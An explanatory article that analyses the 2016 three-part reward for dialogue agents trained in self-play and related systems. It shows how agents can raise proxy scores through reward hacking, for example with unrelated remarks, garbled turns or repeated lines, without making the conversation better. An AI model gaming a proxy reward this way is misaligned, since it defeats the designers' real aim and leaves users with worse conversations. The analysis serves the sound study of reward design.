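# Hand-written rewards for good conversation and how dialogue agents exploit them in self-play

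## Dialogue agents, rewards and simulated conversation

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Some agents perform tasks, such as booking a cinema ticket, and others only chat. Most modern ones are neural networks that learn to reply from large collections of human text. Designers often train them further by having them talk to another program and scoring what they say. The designer has to choose how to compute that score, and training can raise it without improving the conversation.

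Designers hoped such scores would keep dialogue agents from getting stuck in repetitive exchanges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a chat model talk to each other, starting with the line "Where are you going?" The second copy answered that it was going to the restroom. The first replied "See you later", the second replied "See you later", and the exchange never moved on. Another conversation began with a question about age, but soon one copy was repeating "I don't know what you are talking about", and the other answered each time that its partner was talking nonsense. Each line is decent English and a possible reply to the one before it, but neither conversation makes any progress.

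### Imitation and the dull reply

The model behind these loops had learned by imitation. Its designers took film subtitles, roughly 80 million examples, and treated each line as a reply to the two lines before it. A network of this type has an encoder, which turns the context into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to produce a reply word by word. At each step the decoder gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If x is the context and y₁ … yₙ are the words of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product

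p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimize −log p(y | x) over the whole collection, which makes the lines that people wrote as probable as possible. To respond, the program searches for a reply with a high probability and prints it.

That last step produces dull replies. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), Jiwei Li's doctoral dissertation, lists the scores that one such model gave to possible answers to "How old are you?" "I don't know" scored highest, with an average log-probability of −0.79 per word, while "Twenty-five", which answers the question, scored −1.64. These scores correspond to typical per-word probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.19.

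This happens partly because "I don't know" is common in the data and fits almost any question, and partly because specific replies vary far more than dull ones. Suppose a hundred people hear the question about age. Ten say "I don't know", and the other ninety name an age, spread evenly over forty-five ages. Each age then has a probability of 2 percent, and "I don't know" has 10 percent. A program that always prints the most probable reply will never state an age, although nine people in ten did. The replies are dull because the program picks the most probable one, even though the model's frequencies are correct. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) describes the result as a safe but bland average of the training replies.

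Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, had already proposed a remedy, which was to choose replies by mutual information, a measure of how well a reply and its context predict each other. "I don't know" scores poorly because it could follow almost any question, so it gives little indication of which one came before. The program lists probable replies and then re-ranks them. The dissertation reports that, on film subtitles, re-ranking raised the number of distinct word pairs per word of output from 0.133 to 0.288.

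But the "See you later" pair was already using re-ranking. Re-ranking judges one reply at a time, and one farewell presumably predicts the other about equally well in either direction, so the score does little to penalize the echo. In their 2016 simulations, Li and colleagues found that the plain imitation model lasted 2.68 turns on average before it became dull or repeated itself, while the re-ranked model lasted 3.40. They turned to reinforcement learning for a method that would consider how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

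### Conversation as a reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does. Dialogue researchers had used it for years on agents with a specific task, where success is easy to score. In *Deep Dyna-Q*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2018) gave a ticket-booking agent 80 points for a successful booking and subtracted 40 for a failed one. They also subtracted a point for every turn to keep conversations short. Casual chat has no such task, so researchers have to decide what counts as success. A 2016 formula rewarded turns for being easy to answer, informative and coherent.

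In reinforcement learning for dialogue, the *state* is what the speakers have said so far. Li and colleagues kept only the last two turns, while Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, kept all of them. The *action* is what the agent says next. A designer can define it as a whole utterance, which makes the set of possible actions infinite, or as a single word, which limits the set to the vocabulary (20,000 words in the system of Saleh and colleagues).

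The *policy*, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives a probability to each action a in state s. An imitation-trained network is already a policy, and designers normally start from one, because it produces plausible sentences from the first day. The *reward* r is the number that an action earns. The *return* R is the sum of the rewards from that point to the end of the conversation, usually with later rewards counting for less:

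Rₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Peng and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95, so a reward ten turns later counts for about 60 percent as much as an immediate one. Because the return includes later rewards, a reply that reads well can still score low if it leads to a dead end. In the conversation about age, Li and colleagues identified the first "I don't know what you are talking about" as the bad action because it left the other speaker no way to continue.

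The standard way to train such a policy is the policy gradient, in its simplest form called REINFORCE. The program samples a conversation from the current policy, computes the return of each action, and then changes the network's parameters θ by a small step:

θ ← θ + α (Rₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of change that makes the sampled utterance more probable, α is the step size, and b is a baseline, such as the average of earlier rewards. The update makes an utterance more probable if its return exceeds the baseline and less probable if its return is lower.

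The formula never takes a derivative of the reward, so the reward can be anything a program can compute, such as a count of question marks. The formula also doesn't depend on why the reward was high, so it reinforces an utterance that scored well through a flaw in the reward as much as one that earned the same score by being good.

### Who plays the other side

Each round of this training needs new conversations, and human partners are slow and expensive. Peng and colleagues judged that training from scratch with real users costs too much for all but very simple tasks, whereas a simulator can supply unlimited practice. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that simulation also keeps half-trained agents away from the public. They describe the user as the "transition function" of the environment: after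 the agent speaks, the user's reply determines the next state. The choice of partner therefore determines which situations the agent can practise.

The easiest partner to set up is another copy of the agent, an arrangement called self-play. In the 2016 system, both speakers generated their lines with the policy being trained, so the partner changed whenever the agent did. Two copies that learn together can also gradually move away from how people use language, which researchers call language drift.

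Freezing one copy of the agent gives the learning copy a steadier partner. Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained negotiating agents by self-play in *Deal or No Deal?*. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) describes their set-up, in which an agent trained by imitation bargains with a fixed copy of itself and is rewarded with the points it wins in the deal. Saleh and colleagues used a frozen copy for open-ended chat. They stopped each conversation after three turns per side because longer ones were more likely to wander off topic and degenerate.

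A separate simulated user is a different program built to behave like the person. Peng and colleagues adapted one that plays a customer trying to buy a cinema ticket. Recent ones are language models, which designers either prompt to play a user or train on what real users have typed. Prompted models tend to be easier for an agent to deal with than real people are. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested one fixed agent on a benchmark of tasks that it had to complete while talking to a user. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with real people, and between 82.4 and 84.4 percent of the time when three leading commercial models played the user.

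Training on logged human conversations needs no live partner. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, collected people's chats with more than 40 dialogue models over several months and trained new agents on the stored text. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a more recent method of learning from users' conversations. The human replies in a log are real, but an agent that learns only from a fixed log cannot try a new line and see what a person would answer. Its estimates for lines outside the log are guesses, and Jaques and colleagues explain that ordinary training methods make them too high.

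### Proxy rewards and exploitation

The designer wants a good conversation, but the program can only compute a number that stands in for one, called a *proxy reward*. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and the proxy the "proxy gap". *Exploitation*, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy through behaviour that leaves the quality of the conversation unchanged or makes it worse. Wang and colleagues use the term only when the true objective suffers. The milder case, where the score rises but the quality stays the same, also matters to a designer because the training has achieved nothing.

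Suppose a designer reasons that good conversations last, and gives agents one point per turn. The "See you later" pair would collect points for as long as the machine ran, without changing its behavior. Li and colleagues used length only as a test measure, and even then they had to stop counting when a speaker produced one of eight listed dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80 percent of their words.

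*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is "unhackable" relative to a true reward if an increase in the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. A reward of one point per turn doesn't meet this definition, because replacing a short, pleasant chat with an endless farewell raises the proxy return but makes the conversation worse.

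Conversations between dialogue agents can also break down when there is no reward to exploit. The "See you later" pair looped although nobody had trained it on a reward for conversation, and much larger models do the same. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two models of 12 and 13 billion parameters answer each other for 25 turns. Both had been trained only to continue text, so neither had a score to raise, yet 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition. Each model received only the other's latest passage, at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which probably made a loop hard to leave.

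Released chat models also settle into habits. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 topics and found that each model's debates ended in a distinct region, recognisable across topics. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on its model Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90 percent of conversations between copies moved from philosophy through mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols. This evidence is less clean because developers commonly tune chat models on human feedback before release, so such models have been trained on some reward, even if it was never for talking to a copy.

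Showing that an agent exploits its reward requires comparing the agent before and after training on that reward, and finding that the proxy rose while quality, judged in some other way, stayed level or fell. A bad transcript alone is not enough, because a loop that was just as common before training is a fault of the starting model.

Dialogue models have grown much larger since 2016. The dissertation describes networks with four layers of 1,000 units each for reading and four more for writing, and a limit of 20 words on a reply. *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (Patlan, Tripathi and Korde, 2021) describes a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, still trained only to predict text. In 2026 Phan and colleagues used a model with 9 billion parameters just to play the user. Rewards now come from models of human preference (usually with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities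 move away from those it started with), from other language models acting as judges, or from automatic checks of the answer. Wang and colleagues argue that all of these are still proxies, and that each leaves out part of what people want. Suh and colleagues, for instance, rewarded a whole conversation with the average of two judge models' scores out of ten. A more realistic simulated user does not remove the need for such a score because, as *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes, whoever trains an assistant with one must still infer how satisfied that user would be.

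## Writing three qualities of good conversation as a formula

Li and colleagues described good conversations as forward-looking, informative and coherent. They replaced each adjective with a quantity that a program can compute from a turn and the two turns before it, then added the quantities. Knowing what the adjectives meant in the study of human conversation helps in judging those quantities.

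### The qualities in linguistics

The idea of a forward-looking turn comes from research on how one turn shapes the next. In *Opening up Closings* (1973), the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks described "adjacency pairs", in which one speaker's turn calls for a matching turn from the other. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. Once a speaker has recognisably produced the first half, they are expected to stop and let the other person supply the second. Schegloff and Sacks use the term "sequential implicativeness" for the general property that a turn makes a limited range of things relevant next.

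Li and colleagues also cite *On the semantics and pragmatics of linguistic feedback* (Allwood, Nivre and Ahlsén, 1992), which examines how people in a conversation signal contact, perception, understanding and attitude. Allwood's *Obligations and Options in Dialogue* (1994) describes every contribution, except perhaps the first and the last, as pointing both backward to earlier talk and forward to the next turn. Questions are only one way of pointing forward. A request seeks an action, and even a statement such as "The door is open" invites the listener to share the belief and to show whether they do.

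Other researchers turned the idea into a label for transcripts. Core's instructions for annotators, *Forward Looking Function* (1997), define the term as the effect an utterance has on the dialogue that follows. Because that effect can differ from what the speaker intended, annotators may read ahead to see how the listener responded before choosing a label. The 2016 reward instead relies on a model's prediction of the listener's response.

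Li and colleagues cite no linguistic source for "informative" and "coherent". The classic account is by the philosopher Grice (1975), who proposed in *Logic and Conversation* that people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Grice spelled this out in maxims under four headings. The maxims of Quantity are to give as much information as the exchange currently requires, and no more. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant." The maxims of Quality are to say only what one believes and has evidence for, and those of Manner are to be clear, brief and orderly.

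Being informative roughly matches Grice's maxim of Quantity, and being coherent roughly matches Relation. The 2016 reward has no counterpart to Quality, the demand for truth, although Grice thought the other maxims might apply only once a speaker satisfies it. For example, the reward doesn't penalize a chat model for making up its age when it says it is 16. Grice described what listeners assume, including how they work out a speaker's meaning when the speaker openly breaks a maxim. He never proposed a way to score turns, but the maxims are still a useful check on a score because they depend on the conversation's purpose.

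### Ease of answering

The forward-looking quality became "ease of answering": a turn should leave the partner something to say. Li and colleagues measured this through its opposite. They wrote a list of eight dull responses by hand, among them "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about", and computed how improbable each one would be as the next reply:

r₁ = −(1/N_S) · Σₛ (1/Nₛ) · log p(s | a)

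Here a is the new turn, S is the list of dull responses, and N_S is the length of the list, eight. The sum runs over each response s in S, and Nₛ is the number of words in s. Dividing by Nₛ gives an average per word, so that long responses don't dominate the sum. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign makes r₁ zero or positive. An r₁ of 2.0 corresponds to a typical per-word probability of about 0.14 for the dull responses, and an r₁ of 5.0 to about 0.007.

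The probability p comes from the imitation model, which stays frozen while training changes the policy π, so the policy can raise r₁ only by changing the turn a. If the policy supplied the probabilities itself, it could also raise r₁ by becoming less likely to use the eight phrases, regardless of what had just been said.

The list doesn't cover every dull reply. Li and colleagues argued that many others are close to the listed ones in the model's internal representation, so a system less likely to produce the eight is also less likely to produce the others. This is plausible, but they report no test of it.

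A bigger gap is that r₁ doesn't measure how likely good replies are. Schegloff and Sacks describe a turn as forward-looking because it makes particular responses relevant, whereas r₁ only requires eight dull responses to be improbable. A turn can meet that requirement by making every reply improbable. Suppose a garbled turn leads the frozen model to spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Each word of each dull response then has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and r₁ is about 9.9, although nobody could answer the turn.

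The frozen model offers some protection against this, since it would give nonsense a low score if it had learned that "I don't know what you are talking about" is a natural response to it. But the model learned from film subtitles, which presumably contain little gibberish, so its training did little to determine what it predicts after a garbled line. Such lines could score high or low, and a policy that tries many odd turns will find some that score high.

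Sensible turns can also get misleading scores. A question is an obvious way to hand over the conversation, but it can score poorly because "I don't know" is a common reply to questions. In the example from Li's dissertation, that phrase had an average log-probability of −0.79 per word after "How old are you?", so it would contribute only 0.79 to the average if it were on the list. By contrast, a farewell may well get a good score even though it ends the conversation. Schegloff and Sacks include "see you" among the phrases people use to close a conversation, and "I have no idea" is an unlikely reply to it because the expected reply is another farewell.

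The formula also leaves out the earlier turns of the conversation. The frozen model predicts the dull responses from *a* alone, so a line earns the same r₁ wherever it appears. A policy could find one line that scores well and use it in every conversation.

### Information flow

Li and colleagues wanted each speaker to add something new at every turn, and they penalised similarity between a speaker's consecutive turns. Call the speaker's previous turn u. The encoder turns u and a into lists of numbers, h(u) and h(a), and the reward is

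r₂ = −log cos(h(u), h(a)), where cos(h(u), h(a)) = h(u) · h(a) / (‖h(u)‖ ‖h(a)‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths as vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An exact repetition has a cosine of 1 and receives a reward of 0.

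As printed, the 2016 formula mistakenly takes the cosine of the cosine similarity. The surrounding text makes the intention clear, but a programmer who copied the formula literally would award about 0.62 for an exact repetition and 0 for a turn whose vector is at right angles to the previous one, which reverses the aim. Jabri, Aboulbichr and El ouaazizi (2022) repeated the error when they reused the reward in *Improving a Sequence-to-Sequence NLP Model Using a Reinforcement Learning Policy Algorithm*.

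Even in its intended form, the term uses a logarithm that makes the incentive to move away from the previous turn strongest when the two turns already have almost nothing in common. A cosine of 0.9 earns 0.11, a cosine of 0.5 earns 0.69 and a cosine of 0.05 earns 3.0. Lowering the cosine from 0.9 to 0.8 gains a speaker 0.12, while lowering it from 0.15 to 0.05 gains 1.10.

As the cosine approaches zero, the reward grows without limit, and below zero the logarithm has no real value. The formula allows two encoder vectors to have a negative cosine, so a working program needs a rule for that case, which the 2016 paper doesn't give. A programmer could replace every cosine below a small positive floor with the floor itself. This would prevent crashes, but it would also set the largest possible reward for changing the subject. The maximum r₂ is 4.6 with a floor of 0.01 and 13.8 with a floor of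 one in a million.

The reward r₂ always increases as similarity falls, but under Grice's maxim of Quantity a speaker can give either too little information or too much, depending on what the listener needs. Grice compares this to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, the helper should hand over four, rather than two or six.

The term also compares each turn only with the same speaker's previous turn. A speaker can therefore keep r₂ high indefinitely by alternating between two unrelated sentences, and r₂ does not penalize echoing the partner's last line. Two consecutive turns of "mm-hm" earn nothing, although a person telling a long story may need that sign of attention.

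### Semantic coherence

Li and colleagues expected that some turns would score well on the other terms while being ungrammatical or incoherent, and they added a coherence term as a guard. With q standing for the partner's turn, which comes between u and a, it is

r₃ = (1/Nₐ) · log p(a | u, q) + (1/N_q) · log p′(q | a)

Nₐ and N_q are the numbers of words in a and q. The forward half is the average log-probability per word that the frozen imitation model gives to the new turn in its context. The backward half uses a separate model, p′, trained on the same kind of data with the inputs and outputs swapped. It measures how well the reply predicts the partner's line. Both halves are zero or negative, so r₃ is never above zero, and values closer to zero count as more coherent.

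The two halves favour different replies. The forward half gives generic replies higher scores, for the same reason that the imitation model produces them. In the dissertation's example, the real answer, "Twenty-five", scores 0.85 per word lower than "I don't know" on this half. The backward half can make up the difference, because "Twenty-five" is a much better clue to the question. The real answer scores higher overall if it makes each word of the question typically more than about 2.3 times as probable as "I don't know" does.

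A little algebra shows what the combination rewards. Leave out the division by length and the earlier turn u, and treat p and p′ as two views of a single consistent set of probabilities. The mutual information between one particular line and one particular reply is then I = log p(a | q) − log p(a), which also equals log p(q | a) − log p(q). Adding the two conditional terms gives

log p(a | q) + log p(q | a) = 2I + log p(a) + log p(q)

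The partner's line is the same for every candidate reply, so log p(q) doesn't affect their ranking, which depends only on 2I + log p(a). Dull replies score low on I, but log p(a) is highest for the most common replies. This second term usefully penalizes ungrammatical strings, which are rare, but it also preserves some of the advantage of dull replies. The actual formula differs from this identity because it divides by length and uses two separately trained networks, but it has the same trade-off.

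Coherence here means that two neighbouring lines predict each other, which is narrower than making sense. A reply that echoes the previous line can score well, as the exchange of farewells did under re-ranking. A speaker who claims to be 16 and ten turns later claims to be 40 loses no points, because the formula no longer includes the earlier turn. Legitimate changes of subject can also lose points, because a model trained to predict the next subtitle assigns them only as much probability as they had in films. Grice found it "exceedingly difficult" to say how a maxim of relevance should allow for such changes.

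### The weights and what they hide

The complete reward for a turn is a weighted sum:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Li and colleagues state these weights without explaining how they chose them. Jabri and colleagues, who kept the same values, took the 0.5 to mean that coherence makes up "50% of the final reward" and the other terms 25 percent each. That reading assumes the terms have the same scale, but ease of answering is positive, coherence is negative, and information flow can be close to zero for one turn and rise without limit for another.

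The policy gradient subtracts a baseline, so an amount that every possible turn earns equally has no lasting effect on what the policy learns. A term's influence on the policy therefore depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies among the turns the policy might produce. If those turns typically differed by 0.5 in coherence and by 1.5 in information flow, the weighted differences would be 0.25 for coherence and about 0.38 for information flow, even though information flow has half the weight. A designer who wants the weights to reflect priorities has to put the terms on a common scale first, for example by dividing each by its typical variation.

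In this example of how the sum can go wrong, the sentences and scores are invented, but the totals follow from the real formula. An agent says "I work odd hours", and its partner asks "What do you do?" The agent could give a plain answer, answer and add a question, or make an unrelated remark.

| Reply | r₁ (ease) | Cosine | r₂ (flow) | r₃ (coherence) | Total r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I work in a bakery." | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.11 | −3.5 | −1.22 |
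| "I work in a bakery. Do you bake?" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −4.0 | −1.08 |
| "The moon has no post office." | 5.0 | 0.05 | 3.00 | −6.0 | −1.00 |

The plain answer scores 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.11 + 0.5 × (−3.5), or about −1.22. Adding a question improves the total, as the designers would have hoped. But the remark about the moon scores best. Compared with the plain answer, it loses 1.25 through coherence, as intended, but gains 0.75 through ease of answering and 0.72 through information flow, which together outweigh the loss.

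Part of the reason is that only coherence, which carries half the weight, takes account of what the partner has just said. Ease of answering depends on the new turn alone, and information flow depends on the new turn and the speaker's own previous one.

Small changes in the cosines or the weights can also change which reply scores highest. If the cosine for the moon remark were 0.07 instead of 0.05, the answer with a question would score highest. When ease and flow have equal weights, the moon remark scores highest if the weight of coherence is below about 0.52, the answer with a question if it is between 0.52 and 0.61, and the plain answer if it is above 0.61. Working out these thresholds requires knowing how the scores vary as well as what the weights are.

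This is the score for a single turn, but training adds up the rewards over several, so a strange remark could lose its advantage later if it makes the conversation worse. Information flow doesn't penalize the remark, however, because an agent that returns to the subject of work on its next turn is again saying something unlike its own last remark, and receives another high r₂.

Grice also considered conflicts between maxims, such as when a speaker may be unable to give as much information as the listener needs without claiming more than the evidence supports. He noted that some maxims are more urgent than others, and that listeners would judge a speaker more mildly for being long-winded than for saying something the speaker believed to be false. A weighted sum has no such order of priority, so a gain of two points in ease or flow always makes up for a loss of one point in coherence. Li and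 colleagues acknowledged that their reward trades off relevance against avoiding repetition. A designer could limit this tradeoff by requiring a minimum coherence score before the other terms count, or by capping r₂.

### The same aim with the opposite sign

Five years later, another system turned the information-flow idea around. Khandelwal (2021), in *WeaSuL^π*, cites the 2016 work as an inspiration and gives a similar aim for what the paper calls "consistent flow": the agent should keep adding information so that the conversation moves forward. The formula again takes the cosine similarity, written g, between the agent's last two turns. In the notation used above, with v for an utterance drawn at random from a collection of dialogues, it is

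L = max(0, Δ − g(u, a) + g(u, v))

L is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. It is zero when the new turn's similarity to the agent's previous turn exceeds the random utterance's by at least the margin Δ. In an invented example with a margin of 0.3 and a random utterance with a similarity of 0.1, a turn with a similarity of 0.9 has no loss, while a turn with a similarity of 0.05 has a loss of 0.35. The 2016 term would give the first turn a reward of 0.11 and the second a reward of 3.0.

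WeaSuL uses this score less directly than the 2016 system used r₂. Khandelwal first trained the flow module and two others, for relevance and coherence, on human dialogues. An agent then talked to a simulated user, and the modules scored each of the agent's turns. Turns that scored at least 0.8 on every module went into a "very high" category, those between 0.6 and 0.8 into "high", and the rest into "low". Khandelwal used these categories to train a separate network that learned a reward, then trained the agent with that reward.

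The two systems also use different encoders, so a cosine of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both. The flow module learned from real conversations, so its similarity partly reflects whether one turn plausibly follows another. An exact repetition still has the highest possible similarity in either system. Khandelwal dealt with repetition outside the reward, by ending a simulated conversation when two consecutive utterances matched by more than 80 percent. Conversations also ended at 20 turns or when the agent began to produce one of nine dull phrases.

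Three native speakers compared 200 simulated conversations from the new system with ones from a baseline, the language model GPT-2 trained on dialogue. On a collection of everyday conversations, Khandelwal reports that the new system won 76 percent of the comparisons and lost 13 percent. On a second collection, in which speakers have assigned personalities, it won 71 percent and lost 17 percent. The 2016 system, whose flow term rewards the opposite behavior, also won most of its comparisons of whole conversations.

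Neither result shows which sign is right, because both systems changed several things at once and neither paper tests an agent with the flow term removed or reversed. The wins do show that an improvement in the whole system doesn't confirm that any single term is right.

The disagreement is possible because a speaker whose turn resembles their last one may be either repeating themselves or staying on the subject. A reward that penalises similarity can therefore discourage repetition but also favour a speaker who has lost the thread over one who has stayed on topic. Li and colleagues had agents that repeated themselves, so they penalised similarity. Khandelwal used a separate stopping rule for repetition and could use the flow term to keep the agent on track. According to Allwood, an utterance connects to earlier talk and also contributes something new, which suggests a reward that peaks at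 moderate similarity and gives lower scores to both the repeated line and the off-topic remark about the moon.

It would still not specify what a turn should be compared with to decide whether it is new. Schegloff and Sacks quote a conversation in which Ken brings up an unfinished discussion about street racing. Roger replies that he was in a bad accident the night before, and explains that he is picking up the subject. His news is informative because the others hadn't heard it, and relevant because of what Ken has just said. Its similarity to Roger's own previous turn has little effect on whether it is informative or relevant. To score the reply properly, a program would need some estimate of what the listeners already knew and wanted to know, and neither formula includes one.

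A good turn doesn't have to be informative, either. When a topic has run out, a speaker may say only "O.K." or "We-ell". Schegloff and Sacks call these turns possible pre-closings. The speaker passes up the chance to add anything, and the other person can either move towards goodbye or bring up something not yet mentioned. In one 85-page transcript, the first such turn comes on page 20. A reward that requires new information in each turn would discourage these turns, even when they prompt the other person to say something new.

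## Training two agents on the formula, and what they learned to say

Li and colleagues trained their agents in three stages, each starting from the network the previous stage produced. The network first learned to imitate film dialogue, then to prefer replies that fit their particular context. It held practice conversations with a copy of itself only in the last stage, where it received the three-part reward for each turn.

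### From subtitles to a starting policy

The subtitle files used in the first stage don't record who is speaking. When Li and colleagues used the same collection in 2015, they treated every line as a full turn and assumed that neighbouring lines belonged to one conversation, although consecutive lines may come from different scenes or from the same character. Some of the 80 million lines that the network learned to imitate as replies were therefore not replies. These errors also affect the reward, because the frozen imitation model supplies the probabilities for ease of answering and for half of the coherence term.

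A model trained only by imitation would have been a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. In the 2015 experiments on subtitles, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of the imitation model's replies. A policy gradient can only reinforce replies that the agents produce, and two agents that mostly exchange stock phrases rarely produce better ones.

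Re-ranking leaves the network unchanged, so in the second stage Li and colleagues trained it with the mutual-information score as the reward. The network sampled a set of candidate replies for each context, and the program scored each reply with the semantic coherence term. The policy gradient update used that score as the return, and a separate small network estimated the baseline. At first, this update covered only the last words of each reply, while ordinary imitation training covered the rest. Li and colleagues gradually extended it to the whole reply. The agents had therefore trained on one of the reward's three parts before they held any conversations.

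### The practice conversations

Some opening lines, such as Li and colleagues' example "why?", give the other agent little to respond to. To avoid these, they took 10 million subtitle lines and kept the 0.8 million least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". This filter is a one-phrase version of ease of answering, so the agents practised only from openings that already did well on part of the reward. The agents therefore had little practice in rescuing a conversation from a bad start, even though people often start badly when they chat with a program.

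The first agent received the opening line and replied. The second received the opening line and the reply, then responded, and the two continued to alternate. Training began with two-turn conversations and gradually lengthened them to a maximum of five turns, with five candidate replies at each turn. The amount of computation required set this limit. If each candidate leads to five more, there are 25 possible conversations of two turns, 3,125 of five turns and 390,625 of eight turns.

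After each conversation, the program adjusted the policy in the direction

∇J ≈ Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · Σⱼ r(aⱼ, sⱼ)

The second sum is the undiscounted reward for the whole conversation, so the fifth turn counts as much as the first. As printed, it includes rewards from before the utterance in question. An utterance can't affect what came before it, so those rewards cancel out on average and only add noise.

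The five-turn limit matters more, because an utterance gets credit or blame only for what happens within the next four turns. That was enough for the problem the designers had in mind. In the conversation about age, "I don't know what you are talking about" harmed the exchange on the next turn. But the training cannot penalize an utterance for a fault that takes six turns to appear.

### Longer conversations, by a related measure

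Li and colleagues tested each model by letting two copies of it talk from 1,000 opening lines and counting the turns before the conversation became dull or repetitive. The agents trained on the formula averaged 4.48 turns, compared with 3.40 for the re-ranked model and 2.68 for the plain imitation model.

Other researchers rebuilt the method and got similar gains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation*, found that it raised the average number of turns from 2.39 to 4.38 on film subtitles and from 5.82 to 7.32 on Twitter conversations. They used it as a baseline for their own system, so they had no reason to exaggerate its gains.

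The count and the reward have nearly the same definition. The count ended when an agent said one of eight dull phrases, or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80 percent of their words, and the reward penalised close equivalents of both. Agents that earn more reward should therefore last longer by this measure, whether or not anyone would enjoy the conversation. Two agents that took turns making unrelated remarks could reach the maximum.

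The measure does carry some information, because it was based on the words the agents produced, while the reward relied on a frozen model's predictions and on distances between encoder vectors. The longer counts show that lowering the predicted chance of a dull phrase made the agents slower to use one.

In both conversations that the paper prints between trained agents, one speaker eventually says "I don't know what you are talking about", which is on the reward's list of dull responses. The conversations open with the same questions as the two loops that motivated the work. In the first, one speaker is going to the police station, the other offers to come along, and after a short argument the phrase appears on the seventh turn. In the second, a speaker who is 16 asks why the other wants to know, learns that the other had guessed 12, and asks what made them think so. The other replies with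 the phrase on the fifth turn; the untrained pair had reached it on the fourth. In these samples, training delayed the dull response but did not eliminate it.

The second automatic measure, diversity, is less circular because no term in the reward compares replies across different conversations. It divides the number of distinct words in a model's replies by the total number of words. The trained agents scored 0.017, against 0.011 for the re-ranked model and 0.0062 for plain imitation, and their count of distinct word pairs was about a third higher than the re-ranked model's. The agents were therefore not earning the reward by using a single high-scoring line everywhere, though their more varied replies didn't necessarily make more sense.

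The trained agents scored slightly lower than the re-ranked model on BLEU, a conventional measure of how much a reply overlaps with what a person wrote in the same place. On 2,500 exchanges, the trained agents scored 1.28, re-ranking 1.44 and imitation 1.17. Li and colleagues expected this and gave the measure little weight, since they had stopped training the agents to predict the next line.

### What the judges preferred

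Human judges gave the best evidence for the method. Li and colleagues hired crowdworkers to compare the trained agents with the re-ranked model. Three crowdworkers judged each item, and they could call a tie.

| What the judges compared | Items | Trained agents won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, for overall quality | 500 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single replies, for ease of answering | 500 | 52% | 23% | 25% |
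| Simulated conversations of five turns, for overall quality | 200 | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The result in the last row is worth taking seriously because the judges were asked which conversation was better, not about dull phrases, similarity or any other part of the formula. The margin of six to one over 200 conversations is also far too large to be due to chance. Since single replies were about equally good, most of the advantage must come from how the replies worked together, which the designers had hoped to improve by rewarding whole conversations.

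A likely reason is that the re-ranked model often broke down within the five turns the judges read. It lasted 3.40 turns on average by the paper's count, so many of its transcripts probably contained a dull or repeated line. The trained agents lasted about a turn longer. Readers dislike watching two speakers say "See you later" to each other, so the proxy rewards improved the conversation to the extent that they prevented this.

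It is harder to say how much of the margin came from the simulated conversations. The trained agents had been through the second stage, which used mutual information to change the network itself, while the model they were compared with used it only to re-rank a list. The paper has no results for a network that stopped after the second stage. Some of the margin may therefore come from better mutual-information training, which needs neither self-play nor a hand-written reward for ease or information flow.

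The result for ease of answering also calls for caution. The instructions, reproduced in Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, asked judges which of two replies was easier to respond to and promised a bonus for consistent answers. A judge who wants to agree with two strangers may look for an obvious cue, such as a question mark.

The judges read transcripts and never chatted with an agent. In the five-turn comparison, both speakers in each transcript were copies of the same model, so the 72 percent measures how well a model converses with a copy of itself. It does not measure how well the model handles longer conversations, or a human partner who changes the subject or asks the same question twice.

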